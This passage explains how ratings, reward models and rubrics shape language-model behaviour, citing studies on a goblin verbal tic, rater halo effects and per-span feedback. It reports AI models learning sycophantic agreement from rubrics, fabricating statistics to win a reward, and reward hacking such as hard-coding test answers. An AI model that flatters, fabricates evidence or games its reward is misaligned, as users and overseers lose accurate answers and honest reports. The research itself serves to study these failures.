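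OpenAI doesn't describe this signal as direct user ratings or say who or what produced the scores. The case therefore shows what happened when some scorer approved of a style in whole responses, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT's users wanted more goblins.

Staff first checked the word "goblin" after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in a review of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, a second analysis found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". By those figures, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as any other response.

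That concentration suggested that the personality was involved but did not show that the reward was, since the prompt alone might have produced whimsical metaphors. So OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for outputs without them.

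### What a same-task comparison holds fixed

Comparing outputs for the same task is better than correlating the word with the reward across all tasks. Suppose a scorer is indifferent to goblins and gives every fantasy story 8 points and every tax answer 5. If half of 100 stories and two of 100 tax answers mention a goblin, outputs with goblins average 7.9 points and outputs without them 6.0. The gap is almost two points because goblins appear mostly in stories, which score higher anyway. Within each task the difference is zero. Comparing outputs within a task cancels the task's effect on the score, just as comparing two responses to one prompt cancels the prompt's effect on raters' judgments.

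Other differences between the outputs do not cancel out. An output that mentions a goblin is probably also more playful, with more metaphors, and may be longer. If the scorer rewards playfulness but not creatures, goblin outputs will still score higher within each task. OpenAI could have tested whether the creature itself affected the score by replacing "goblin" with "glitch", changing nothing else and scoring the output again, much as Reber and colleagues do with their paired rewrites. OpenAI's account does not include such a test.

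Developers can correct the scorer if it gives higher scores to creature words themselves. But if the words merely accompany playfulness, any reward for playfulness may bring them back, and developers would need to penalise the words separately or accept them.

The 76.2% also measures how consistent the pattern was, not its size, so a tiny advantage in most datasets would produce the same figure as a large one. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, 16 of them positive. If the word made no difference, 16 or more out of 21 independent datasets would favour it only about 1.3% of the time.

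OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 does not test these changes, because it started training before the company found the cause. It used the words even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them. Because the company changed the reward and the data together, a decline in the words' use in later models would not show which change mattered more.

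### How a rewarded habit spreads

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the prompt. For example, if the rate had tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. Few users would notice one response in 3,000, but the next stage of training could raise the rate further. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model trained to be playful writes outputs with creature words, and developers reuse some of those outputs as example answers for further training. A search of GPT-5.5's example answers found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from reinforcement learning and how much from this reuse.

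Some research suggests that a prompt can limit when a model shows a habit it learned in training. In inoculation prompting, developers add to the training data an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting*, report that models trained this way show much less of the behaviour than models trained on the same data without the instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar benefit in four settings, using instructions such as "hard-code the program's answers so that it passes the tests".

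The Nerdy prompt did not confine the creature words in this way. One possible reason is that it asked for playful language but not creatures, so the model did not learn to treat goblins as something a prompt had requested. Reusing the outputs as examples could also have separated the habit from its prompt. Nobody has tested either explanation on OpenAI's models.

Rewarding one habit can also change a model's other traits. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI describes how training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in many others. Good habits can spread too. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded traits such as truthfulness in one open model and saw improvements on alignment tests that were not part of the training, but the effect was much weaker in the other models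 they tried.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured such side effects in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They strengthened or weakened one of 24 traits at a time in three models, using prompts, worked examples, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. An AI judge then scored the models on all 24 traits. Across 237 successful runs, the other traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the targeted one, and they tended to move further when the targeted trait did.

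The side effects were often in surprising directions. Fine-tuning models to be more cooperative also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5 forecast the side effects of fine-tuning from descriptions of the traits and the experiment, but its forecasts had a correlation of at most about 0.35 with the actual effects. The effects of the same fine-tuning on other models were a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.71. The training method also mattered, since the side effects of reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of fine-tuning. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination once, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any particular pair of traits. Knowing which component the approval rewards is not enough for a developer to predict everything that training on it will change.

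### What the source of approval could see

In the reading experiment, anyone with the passage and enough time could find the errors in the false answers, but the reward models did not have the passage and the evaluators had only three minutes. More time or better tools would help in such cases, though automatic detection may not. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faults planted in another model's programs, but it did little better than guessing on the wrong programs from their own trained model.

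The flattery in GPT-4o's responses was visible, but people who liked it had no reason to report it as a fault. A user who reads that their business plan is superb can't tell from that response alone whether the assistant would have praised a bad plan as warmly. They would need to see how the assistant responds to bad plans, which OpenAI could check but an individual rater normally could not.

The overuse of "goblin" was the easiest of the three problems to notice. According to Gizmodo, some users complained that the word appeared in "almost every conversation". One goblin in one answer is harmless and may even be charming, as OpenAI remarked. The problem was how often the word appeared across thousands of responses. A scorer could judge every response carefully, find nothing wrong with any of them and still train a model that constantly mentions goblins. Asking the scorer for more detail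 about each response would not help unless someone also counted words across all the responses.

Approval can even pass on a preference that appears nowhere in the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of numbers or invented syllables. They instructed or trained an AI judge to prefer one animal, such as the elephant. The judge gave each list a single score, and reinforcement learning favoured the higher-scoring lists. The judge wrote nothing that the model could read, and the rules for the lists blocked the animals' names. Kim and Choi then repeated the training with a judge that preferred a different animal and compared the two resulting models.

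In 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, each model ended up favouring its own judge's animal more than the other model did, by a statistically reliable amount. In most versions, both models' preferences shifted in the same direction, one further than the other. The judges had slightly favoured certain strings, such as syllables sharing letters with the animal's name. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared. The effect was small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by several per cent, and often too weak to change the model's answers. They did not detect it when the judge came from a different model family. Still, a person reading the lists would have seen only syllables and numbers, and the preference became measurable only when the researchers compared models trained under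 different judges.

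## Ratings of separate aspects and the halo effect

Developers can ask raters to score each aspect of a response separately, instead of inferring their views of each aspect from their judgements of whole responses. But psychologists have objected for more than a century that people who score separate qualities tend to let their general impression influence every score. This is called the halo effect, and it can reintroduce the confounding that the separate scores were meant to remove.

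### Cadets and a lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, after studying ratings of military personnel. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of his figures. One judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets for intelligence had a correlation of 0.51 with the same judge's ratings for physique, 0.58 with those for leadership and 0.64 with those for character. When eight judges rated the same men, their ratings of general ability as an officer had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ratings of flying ability, a highly specialised skill.

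Thorndike's correlation between ratings of intelligence and physique could arise if a general impression of the cadet counted as much in each rating as the quality being rated. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the quality and the impression, that the two vary equally across cadets, and that intelligence and physique are unrelated. Half the variation in each rating then comes from the shared impression, so the correlation between the ratings is 0.5.

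However, correlations can't prove that this happened. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out that people with pleasant personalities may really be better looking on average. Differences in taste can also produce a correlation. In their example, a football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, while a drama student likes wit and a lean build. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, both raters will give higher marks for looks to the men they like, even if how much they like a man and how they rate his looks don't influence each other.

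In one experiment, 118 students each watched one of two filmed seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one interview but cold and distrustful in the other, where he explained that he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

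Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Opinions of his accent were evenly split after the warm interview and overwhelmingly negative after the cold one.

He might have smiled more in the warm interview, so the researchers showed both films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions, so the difference in the first group's ratings of those qualities must have come from what that group heard. The silent films couldn't rule out a change in his accent.

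Most participants denied that liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. If developers ask raters to explain their scores, the explanations are therefore unlikely to reveal a halo effect.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish between a weak form of the effect, in which people use a general impression to guess at a quality they know little about, and a strong form, in which the impression changes how they judge a quality they can observe directly. Both can happen with AI responses. A rater can observe a reply's tone by reading it, but has to look up a date in it to check that it is accurate. A rater who doesn't look it up has to guess, and may have little to go on except how good the reply seems.

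### Correlated responses and correlated impressions

Psychologists distinguish true halo, a correlation between the qualities themselves, from illusory halo, a correlation that raters add. True halo is common in AI responses because a stronger model usually writes answers that are both more accurate and clearer. Even perfect raters would therefore give correlated scores for accuracy and clarity. An analyst who mistakes this correlation for rater error will remove real information. The opposite mistake is to treat one general impression as several independent pieces of evidence.

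Correlations between ratings may be a poor guide to whether the rated qualities really go together (true halo) or the raters only made them seem to (illusory halo). In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated sets of videotapes that differed widely in how closely the rated qualities went together. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations between ratings, and only extreme differences changed them reliably. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, concludes that researchers had not managed to separate true from illusory halo, and recommends that applied studies stop using halo measures as outcomes.

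A more reliable test is to change one aspect, leave another alone, and ask about the one that did not change. The four replies about the business plan allow this, because each combination of correctness and flattery can appear equally often. Suppose raters score only accuracy, from 1 to 5, with these hypothetical averages:

| Average accuracy score | Plain | Flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.2 | 4.4 |
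| Wrong | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Praise doesn't change the arithmetic, so raters without a halo effect would give the same score across each row. Here praise adds 0.2 points to a correct reply and 0.9 to a wrong one. A reward model trained on these accuracy scores would learn to reward praise, especially in wrong replies, although nobody asked the raters about tone.

Developers can also give each aspect to a different group of raters, but this removes only part of the halo effect. An extended model of Thorndike's ratings could make half the variation in the general impression personal to each rater and half common to everyone, perhaps because nearly all raters like a friendly opening. The correlation between scores for two unrelated aspects would still be 0.5 if one person scored both, but would fall to 0.25 if two people scored one each. The remaining correlation comes from the impression the raters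 share, so averaging over more of them would not remove it.

### What crowdworkers noticed, and what they missed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used separate groups, deliberate changes to the responses and their own checks to study ratings of AI outputs. They began with ten types of error that a response to almost any request should avoid:

- harmful or offensive content
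- mistakes in grammar or spelling
- going beyond a chatbot's role, for example by offering to make a phone call
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions about format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request, which they call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

One group of crowdworkers marked which of these errors each output contained. Other crowdworkers scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they considered important. Nobody could do both tasks, so one person's impression of an output could not affect both its error marks and its quality score. The 900 outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four AI models, along with human-written versions.

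The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had an effect. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other four each occurred in under 1% of outputs, so the regression had little chance of detecting an effect.

People may mind factual errors more than the low weight on them suggests, because an error can lower a rater's score only if the rater notices it. If noticing a factual error lowers a rater's score by one point, but raters notice only one in five, such errors will lower scores by an average of 0.2 points each. A reward model trained on the overall scores would learn the same 0.2-point penalty if raters noticed every error but minded each one only that much.

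The crowdworkers who marked errors also had trouble telling the types of error apart. As an attention check, some of them saw a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for false statements and self-contradiction, which it should be no more likely than usual to contain. Their instructions had specifically said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factuality.

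Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators formed an early opinion of each response and that this influenced their judgement of individual errors. The evidence fits this explanation, although some annotators may have misread the instructions and treated an answer to the wrong question as factually wrong. Marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. These are easier to see, so annotators had less need to guess.

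### How assertive wording hides errors

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, or in an authoritative and persuasive one. They used other instructions to request simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table gives the share of outputs with each error, excluding refusals.

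| Manner of the response | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowdworkers | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses and 9% for assertive ones. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

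The researchers' own figures are imprecise because a sample of 300 spread over five writing styles gives only about 60 outputs for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore only two or three outputs. The researchers also knew what they were studying, and they describe their checks as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

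These results are a problem for anyone hoping to correct an overall rating with a separate accuracy score. If confident wording raises both scores, they will agree but both be too high. Assertiveness ratings from a third group of crowdworkers had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. Hosking and colleagues could not establish the direction of this effect, since good responses may also come across as more assertive.

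They found preliminary signs that RLHF makes the problem worse. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than a Cohere model whose responses people rated equally good. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive about RLHF, but it does show that less assertive responses can score just as well.

Asking about aspects can also change the overall score. The crowdworkers who looked for errors also gave a quality score, and almost every type of error correlated more strongly with their scores than with the scores of the group that never saw the list. A developer could use this effect by making raters check the facts before they choose. But the resulting scores would reflect the judgments of people who have just read a checklist, unlike ordinary users.

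### Asking one question at a time

Whether separate questions help seems to depend partly on who answers them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had mistakes typical of English learners. Half the versions were about 100 words long and half about 50. Judges compared the answers in pairs, first overall and then separately for accuracy, helpfulness and language. Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

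GPT-4 gave long answers with several minor factual errors an overall rating of 1,206 and short, correct answers 1,096. When it judged accuracy in a separate query, it rated the long answers 993 and the short ones 1,158. These ratings correspond to the long answers winning 65% of comparisons with the short ones overall, but only 28% on accuracy.

Crowdworkers hardly benefited from being asked about accuracy separately. They rated short, correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955, which is close to an even split. One of the major errors was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. People with a master's degree from an English-speaking country were much better at finding factual errors, though they still missed some. The crowdworkers probably struggled because they did not check the facts, and asking a separate question does not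 solve that problem.

AI judges have halo effects too. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of their use, warns that these judges often conflate dimensions such as fluency and relevance. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the effect with 12 AI judges and 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored an essay on all five of the exam's criteria in one response. Raw correlations between the scores would mostly reflect good writers doing well on several criteria. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model of how good each essay was, how severe each judge was and how hard each criterion was, then measured the correlation between the parts of the scores that the model did not explain.

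These leftover correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When six of the cheaper judges scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed a drop. This is the most direct evidence that separate calls reduce a judge's halo effect, but it doesn't show that the scores became more accurate. Separate calls could also add random variation, which would weaken the correlations without improving any score.

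Sunkavalli also tried to compare the AI judges with trained human raters. An initial comparison suggested the AI judges had the stronger halo effect. But when they scored the same English essays on the same traits as the humans, none showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. The human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 in one analysis and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another, depending on whose scores went into the statistical model. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved.

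### Reward models with several scores

Despite these problems, ratings by aspect give a reward model more to learn from. The best-known collection, Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (2024), has about 21,000 responses. At least three people scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these data predicts all five scores, so a developer can see whether a response scored high for being correct or for being long.

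Some of the scores are nearly redundant. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of about 0.94. Much of this may be true halo, because a wrong answer is rarely helpful and "helpfulness" here is close to an overall rating. Raters may also have assumed that responses they liked were correct. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, perhaps because it describes a response without praising or criticising it, so a rater's general impression has less influence on the score.

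A high correlation between two aspects makes it harder to learn how much each one matters. When an analyst estimates the weights of both aspects together, a correlation of ρ between them multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1 / (1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.94, this factor is about 8.6, so the analyst would need more than eight times as many ratings to estimate each weight as precisely as with uncorrelated aspects. Without these extra ratings, reward models in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's simulations with UltraFeedback became worse at judging pairs in which the two aspects conflicted.

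Nvidia's later collections have relied more on overall judgements. HelpSteer2-Preference added annotators' preferences between the two responses to each prompt, with a rating of how strong each preference was and a written reason for it. HelpSteer3 contains similar preferences across more languages and types of task.

### Choosing the weights

Training needs a single number, so someone has to combine the aspect scores, and the weights they choose can determine which reply wins even when the raters' scores stay the same. Suppose reply A scores 4 for correctness and 2 for tone, while reply B scores 3 and 4. If both aspects count equally, B wins by 7 to 6. If correctness counts double, they tie at 10. If it counts triple, A wins by 14 to 13.

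A developer can set the weights by hand. Nvidia, for example, has combined the five HelpSteer scores with fixed weights, including a negative one for verbosity. Weights set this way can be inspected, but they reflect the developer's view of what matters rather than the raters'.

The alternative is to learn the weights from people's choices between whole responses. ArmoRM, a reward model that academic researchers published in 2024, does this. It is built on Meta's Llama 3 and learned from several rating datasets to predict 19 separate scores, for aspects such as correctness, safety and code readability. A small network reads the prompt and assigns each score a weight, so safety can count for more when a request is risky, and code for more when the question is about programming. The weights are never negative, and they add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on pairwise choices, using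 the Bradley–Terry model.

Because the weights are learned from holistic choices, correctness and friendliness may still be confounded. The aspect scores make this problem smaller, because it now involves 19 known quantities instead of every feature of the text. But if one of those scores already contains a halo, its weight will also apply to the halo.

ArmoRM also cannot represent some preferences, because the weights it gives to its scores depend on the prompt and not on the response. If it scored correctness and flattery separately, it could not represent rater 3 from the earlier example, who enjoys flattery only in a correct answer.

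Many of ArmoRM's aspect scores rise with length, so its developers added a correction:

corrected score = aspect score − λ × verbosity score

They chose a separate λ for each aspect so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset. For example, suppose λ = 0.5, and one answer scores 3.6 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity, while another scores 3.2 and 2. Their corrected helpfulness scores are 2.1 and 2.2, so the shorter answer moves ahead. Like LMArena's style adjustment, the correction can penalise useful detail along with padding.

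### Written rubrics

Broad aspects such as helpfulness leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. A rubric replaces them with a list of specific things to look for, often written for a single prompt. AI judges now commonly use rubrics. *CDRRM* (2026), which generates rubrics for reward models, gives the usual reason, which is that without explicit criteria, AI judges react to the order and length of the responses and may contradict themselves when they repeat an assessment.

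A rubric for the business-plan reply might award 5 points for the figure of 4,000 units, 2 for working out that each sale contributes $15, 1 for clear wording and 1 for avoiding empty praise. The correct, plain reply gets all 9 points. The correct, flattering one gets 8, and the wrong, plain one gets 2. The scores for each item show where a reply lost points, which an overall score would not.

The person who wrote this rubric still chose the weights, but may not have chosen the ones they intended. A reply that gets the contribution wrong will almost certainly get the final figure wrong too, so it loses 7 points for one mistake instead of 5. The guidelines for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses rubrics, are meant to prevent such double counting. They require each item to be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable by a judge, and not depend on the score for another item. The last requirement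 is hard to meet because later steps in real reasoning usually depend on earlier ones.

A judge can apply a rubric item by item or all at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements for its main results, citing research on halo effects in both people and AI judges. Judging each item separately means that a ten-item rubric needs ten calls to the judge for each response instead of one. These calls add up in training, which may involve scoring several responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts.

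Rubrics can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a judge can guess the likely verdict from a rubric's wording alone, without seeing any response. For instance, if responses almost never meet a very demanding item, a judge could fail every response and still agree with human graders most of the time. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) raises a similar doubt about whether agreement shows that a judge is good. In its tests, scorers that ignored the quality being judged still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

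Such a judge does more harm in training than in a report. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* warns that a model in training may exploit any difference the judge cannot detect. If a rubric item awards points for supporting claims with evidence and the judge can't tell a real study from an invented one, both earn the points, and the invented one is easier to produce. When Wen and colleagues trained a reading model on a single overall score, it learned to fabricate statistics. Awarding points specifically for evidence, without checking it, could encourage fabrication more directly.

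### Rubrics that reward agreement

Even a judge that applies its rubric faithfully can reward something the developer did not want, because one named aspect may cover several qualities. "Supportive" can mean that a reply is kind or that it takes the user's side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this ambiguity could make a model sycophantic.

The researchers started with 3,602 values that earlier work had identified in real conversations with an AI assistant, and used an automated search to pick 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic replies. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write a grading rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Several rubrics defined the value partly as agreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually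 wrong".

Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it by prioritizing its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model under each of the 40 rubrics. For every prompt, the model wrote several responses, the judge scored them, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The researchers then gave all the models the same messages, more than 3,000 in total, designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. A separate grader, which did not see the training rubrics, identified the responses that agreed with a claim they should have challenged.

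| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement under the emphasising rubrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

After 1,000 steps, models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the suppressing rubrics. The rate was higher with the emphasising rubrics for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. The difference had grown at every measurement, so longer training might have increased it further.

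Part of the gap comes from the suppressing rubrics. A model trained with a neutral judge had an inappropriate agreement rate of 37.89% on these messages. Stressing a value raised that rate by about two points, and suppressing the value lowered it by about one. Most of the inappropriate agreement therefore did not depend on the rubrics.

The values were not typical, because the researchers had selected them to produce this effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, stressing the value increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. They say the result shows that a rubric can introduce pressure to agree, but does not estimate how often rubrics in commercial use do so. The danger depends on how a rubric defines its value. A developer can check this before training by reading the rubric, or by giving the judge a kind correction and a kind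 reply that wrongly agrees, and seeing which one scores higher.

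## Feedback on marked spans of text

A low accuracy score means that something in a response is false, but it doesn't identify the false words. A rater who highlights the "$10" in the wrong, plain reply about the business plan has done part of the credit assignment, working out how much each part of a response contributed to its overall score. With only overall scores, training has to locate the error by comparing many responses with and without it.

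### What location adds

Wu and colleagues ran a small experiment on toxic language to test how much it helps to tell a model where in its text the problem is. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue prompts without becoming toxic, using ratings from an automatic toxicity detector. One version received a single reward at the end of each text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the detector's rating since the previous sentence. If the rating is 0.1 after the first sentence and 0.7 after the second and third, the second sentence receives −0.6 and the third receives 0. These rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in where the reward arrived.

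The untrained model's average toxicity was 0.192. Training with one reward per text lowered it to 0.130, and training with one per sentence lowered it to 0.081. The per-sentence version also produced more fluent text than the single-reward version. The researchers tuned each version's settings separately, and the single-reward version had a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which may account for some of the gap.

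### One reward model for each kind of error

In their main experiment, a small language model answered factual questions, each from a few Wikipedia passages, and crowdworkers marked the faults in about 2,850 of the answers. The researchers used these marks to train a separate reward model for each of three kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Unit that receives a reward | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
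| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, divided at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| False or unsupported by the passages | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | A score learned from comparisons | 0.3 |

They chose these units after two workers had marked the same 300 answers. The workers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed on whether a part of a sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent 83% of the time, on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. (Mathematical solutions avoid the boundary problem, because raters can label each step.)

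During training, each reward arrives at the last token of the unit it applies to:

reward at a token = sum of (weight × score) for every unit that ends there − penalty for drifting from the original model

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that begins "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" and then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, so it gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The complete answer gets another 0.3 at the end. In the same example, a reward model for whole answers gives −0.35 at the end, which penalizes the true sentence along with the false one.

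For comparison, the same workers also judged whole answers in pairs, with four answers to each question. Each task took about six minutes per question, while writing a good answer from scratch took about 15. The next table shows how the trained models' answers scored.

| | Parts without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
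| Before reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Trained on whole-answer preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Trained on marked errors | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These scores came from the three reward models, which favours the model trained to maximise them. But people who compared answers to 200 test questions also found fewer factual errors from the model trained on marked errors than from the one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. For overall quality, the judges preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%. That is 61 wins to 49, a gap that chance could easily produce, so it's less clear that people liked its answers more.

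The comparison also changes two things at once, since the marks record both the kind of error and its location. Finer categories alone don't guarantee an improvement. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* that, for AI-generated images, reward models trained on overall scores could outperform those trained on separate attributes.

### Changing or removing one reward

Separate rewards let a developer see how each one affects the answers. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on the relevance reward from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter. The share of parts without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence rose from 51% to 64%, but the share of factually correct sentences fell from 82% to 76%, and completeness fell too. Lowering the weight to 0.2 had the opposite effects. This is probably because the relevance model penalises background information,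 which is usually accurate when copied from the passages.

They also retrained the model with one reward removed at a time. The scores below come from a different set of questions, so the first row doesn't match the previous table.

| Reward removed | Parts without irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
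| None | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 100% |
| Relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 176% |
| Factual accuracy | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 77% |
| Completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 92% |

The model copied large parts of the passages into its answers when the relevance reward was removed. Without the accuracy reward, it answered directly but ignored the passages and made things up. Each reward limited the side effects of another, so a developer who drops a category because raters seldom mention it may change much more of the model's behavior than that category covers.

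### From disliked spans to comparisons

Marked spans can also produce comparisons between whole responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in long responses from an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The responses answered questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. For each span, annotators ticked reasons from a list, such as "too wordy" or "misrepresents its source".

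The same Llama model then rewrote the response from left to right, addressing one disliked span at a time. Each new version became the preferred response in a comparison with the version before it. If an automatic check found the edits in a sequence too extensive, the researchers discarded the sequence and regenerated it.

Suppose a rater marks both the praise and the "$10" in the wrong, flattering reply about the business plan. The first edit removes the praise and the second corrects the sum. Comparing each version with the one before it gives one comparison about flattery and one about correctness. Comparing the original with the final version would give a single pair that differs in both, and a model trained on it could not learn which change mattered.

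The dataset contains 277 responses with 1,303 disliked spans and one edit per span. Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and compare two responses, only 9% longer than to compare them without marking, probably because they had to read both closely anyway. The researchers trained copies of the model on different kinds of comparison, and human judges compared the copies' answers to 40 new prompts.

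| Training comparisons | Number of pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 |
| Choices between two whole responses | 277 | 1465 |
| Original against first edit | 277 | 1525 |
| Original against full rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Single edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The 169-point lead over ordinary choices means winning about 73% of the time. It is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. An AI judge, which made far more comparisons, put the lead at 253. The 22-point lead over full rewrites means winning about 53% of the time and is not significant. Separating the edits may therefore matter less than the business-plan example suggests, at least with so little data.

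The lead over ordinary choices doesn't show that marking spans caused the improvement. With ordinary choices, the model learned from the better of two responses it had already written, while the other methods gave it new text that answered specific criticisms. CH-Wang and colleagues did not test rewrites guided by a general comment on the whole response, which would have shown how much the marks contributed. But better text alone was not enough, since training on the finished rewrites as examples, without comparisons, left the rating at 1377.

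### One edit as a controlled experiment

Suppose an analyst removes only "This is a superb plan" from the correct, flattering reply. The sum is the same in both versions, so only the rater's weight on flattery affects the choice. A rater with a weight of 0.5 chooses the flattering version 62.2% of the time, and one with a weight of −0.5 chooses it 37.8% of the time.

This only approximates a controlled experiment, because removing the sentence also shortens the reply. The result applies only to flattery in a correct reply, so it would reveal nothing about rater 3's indifference to flattery in a wrong one.

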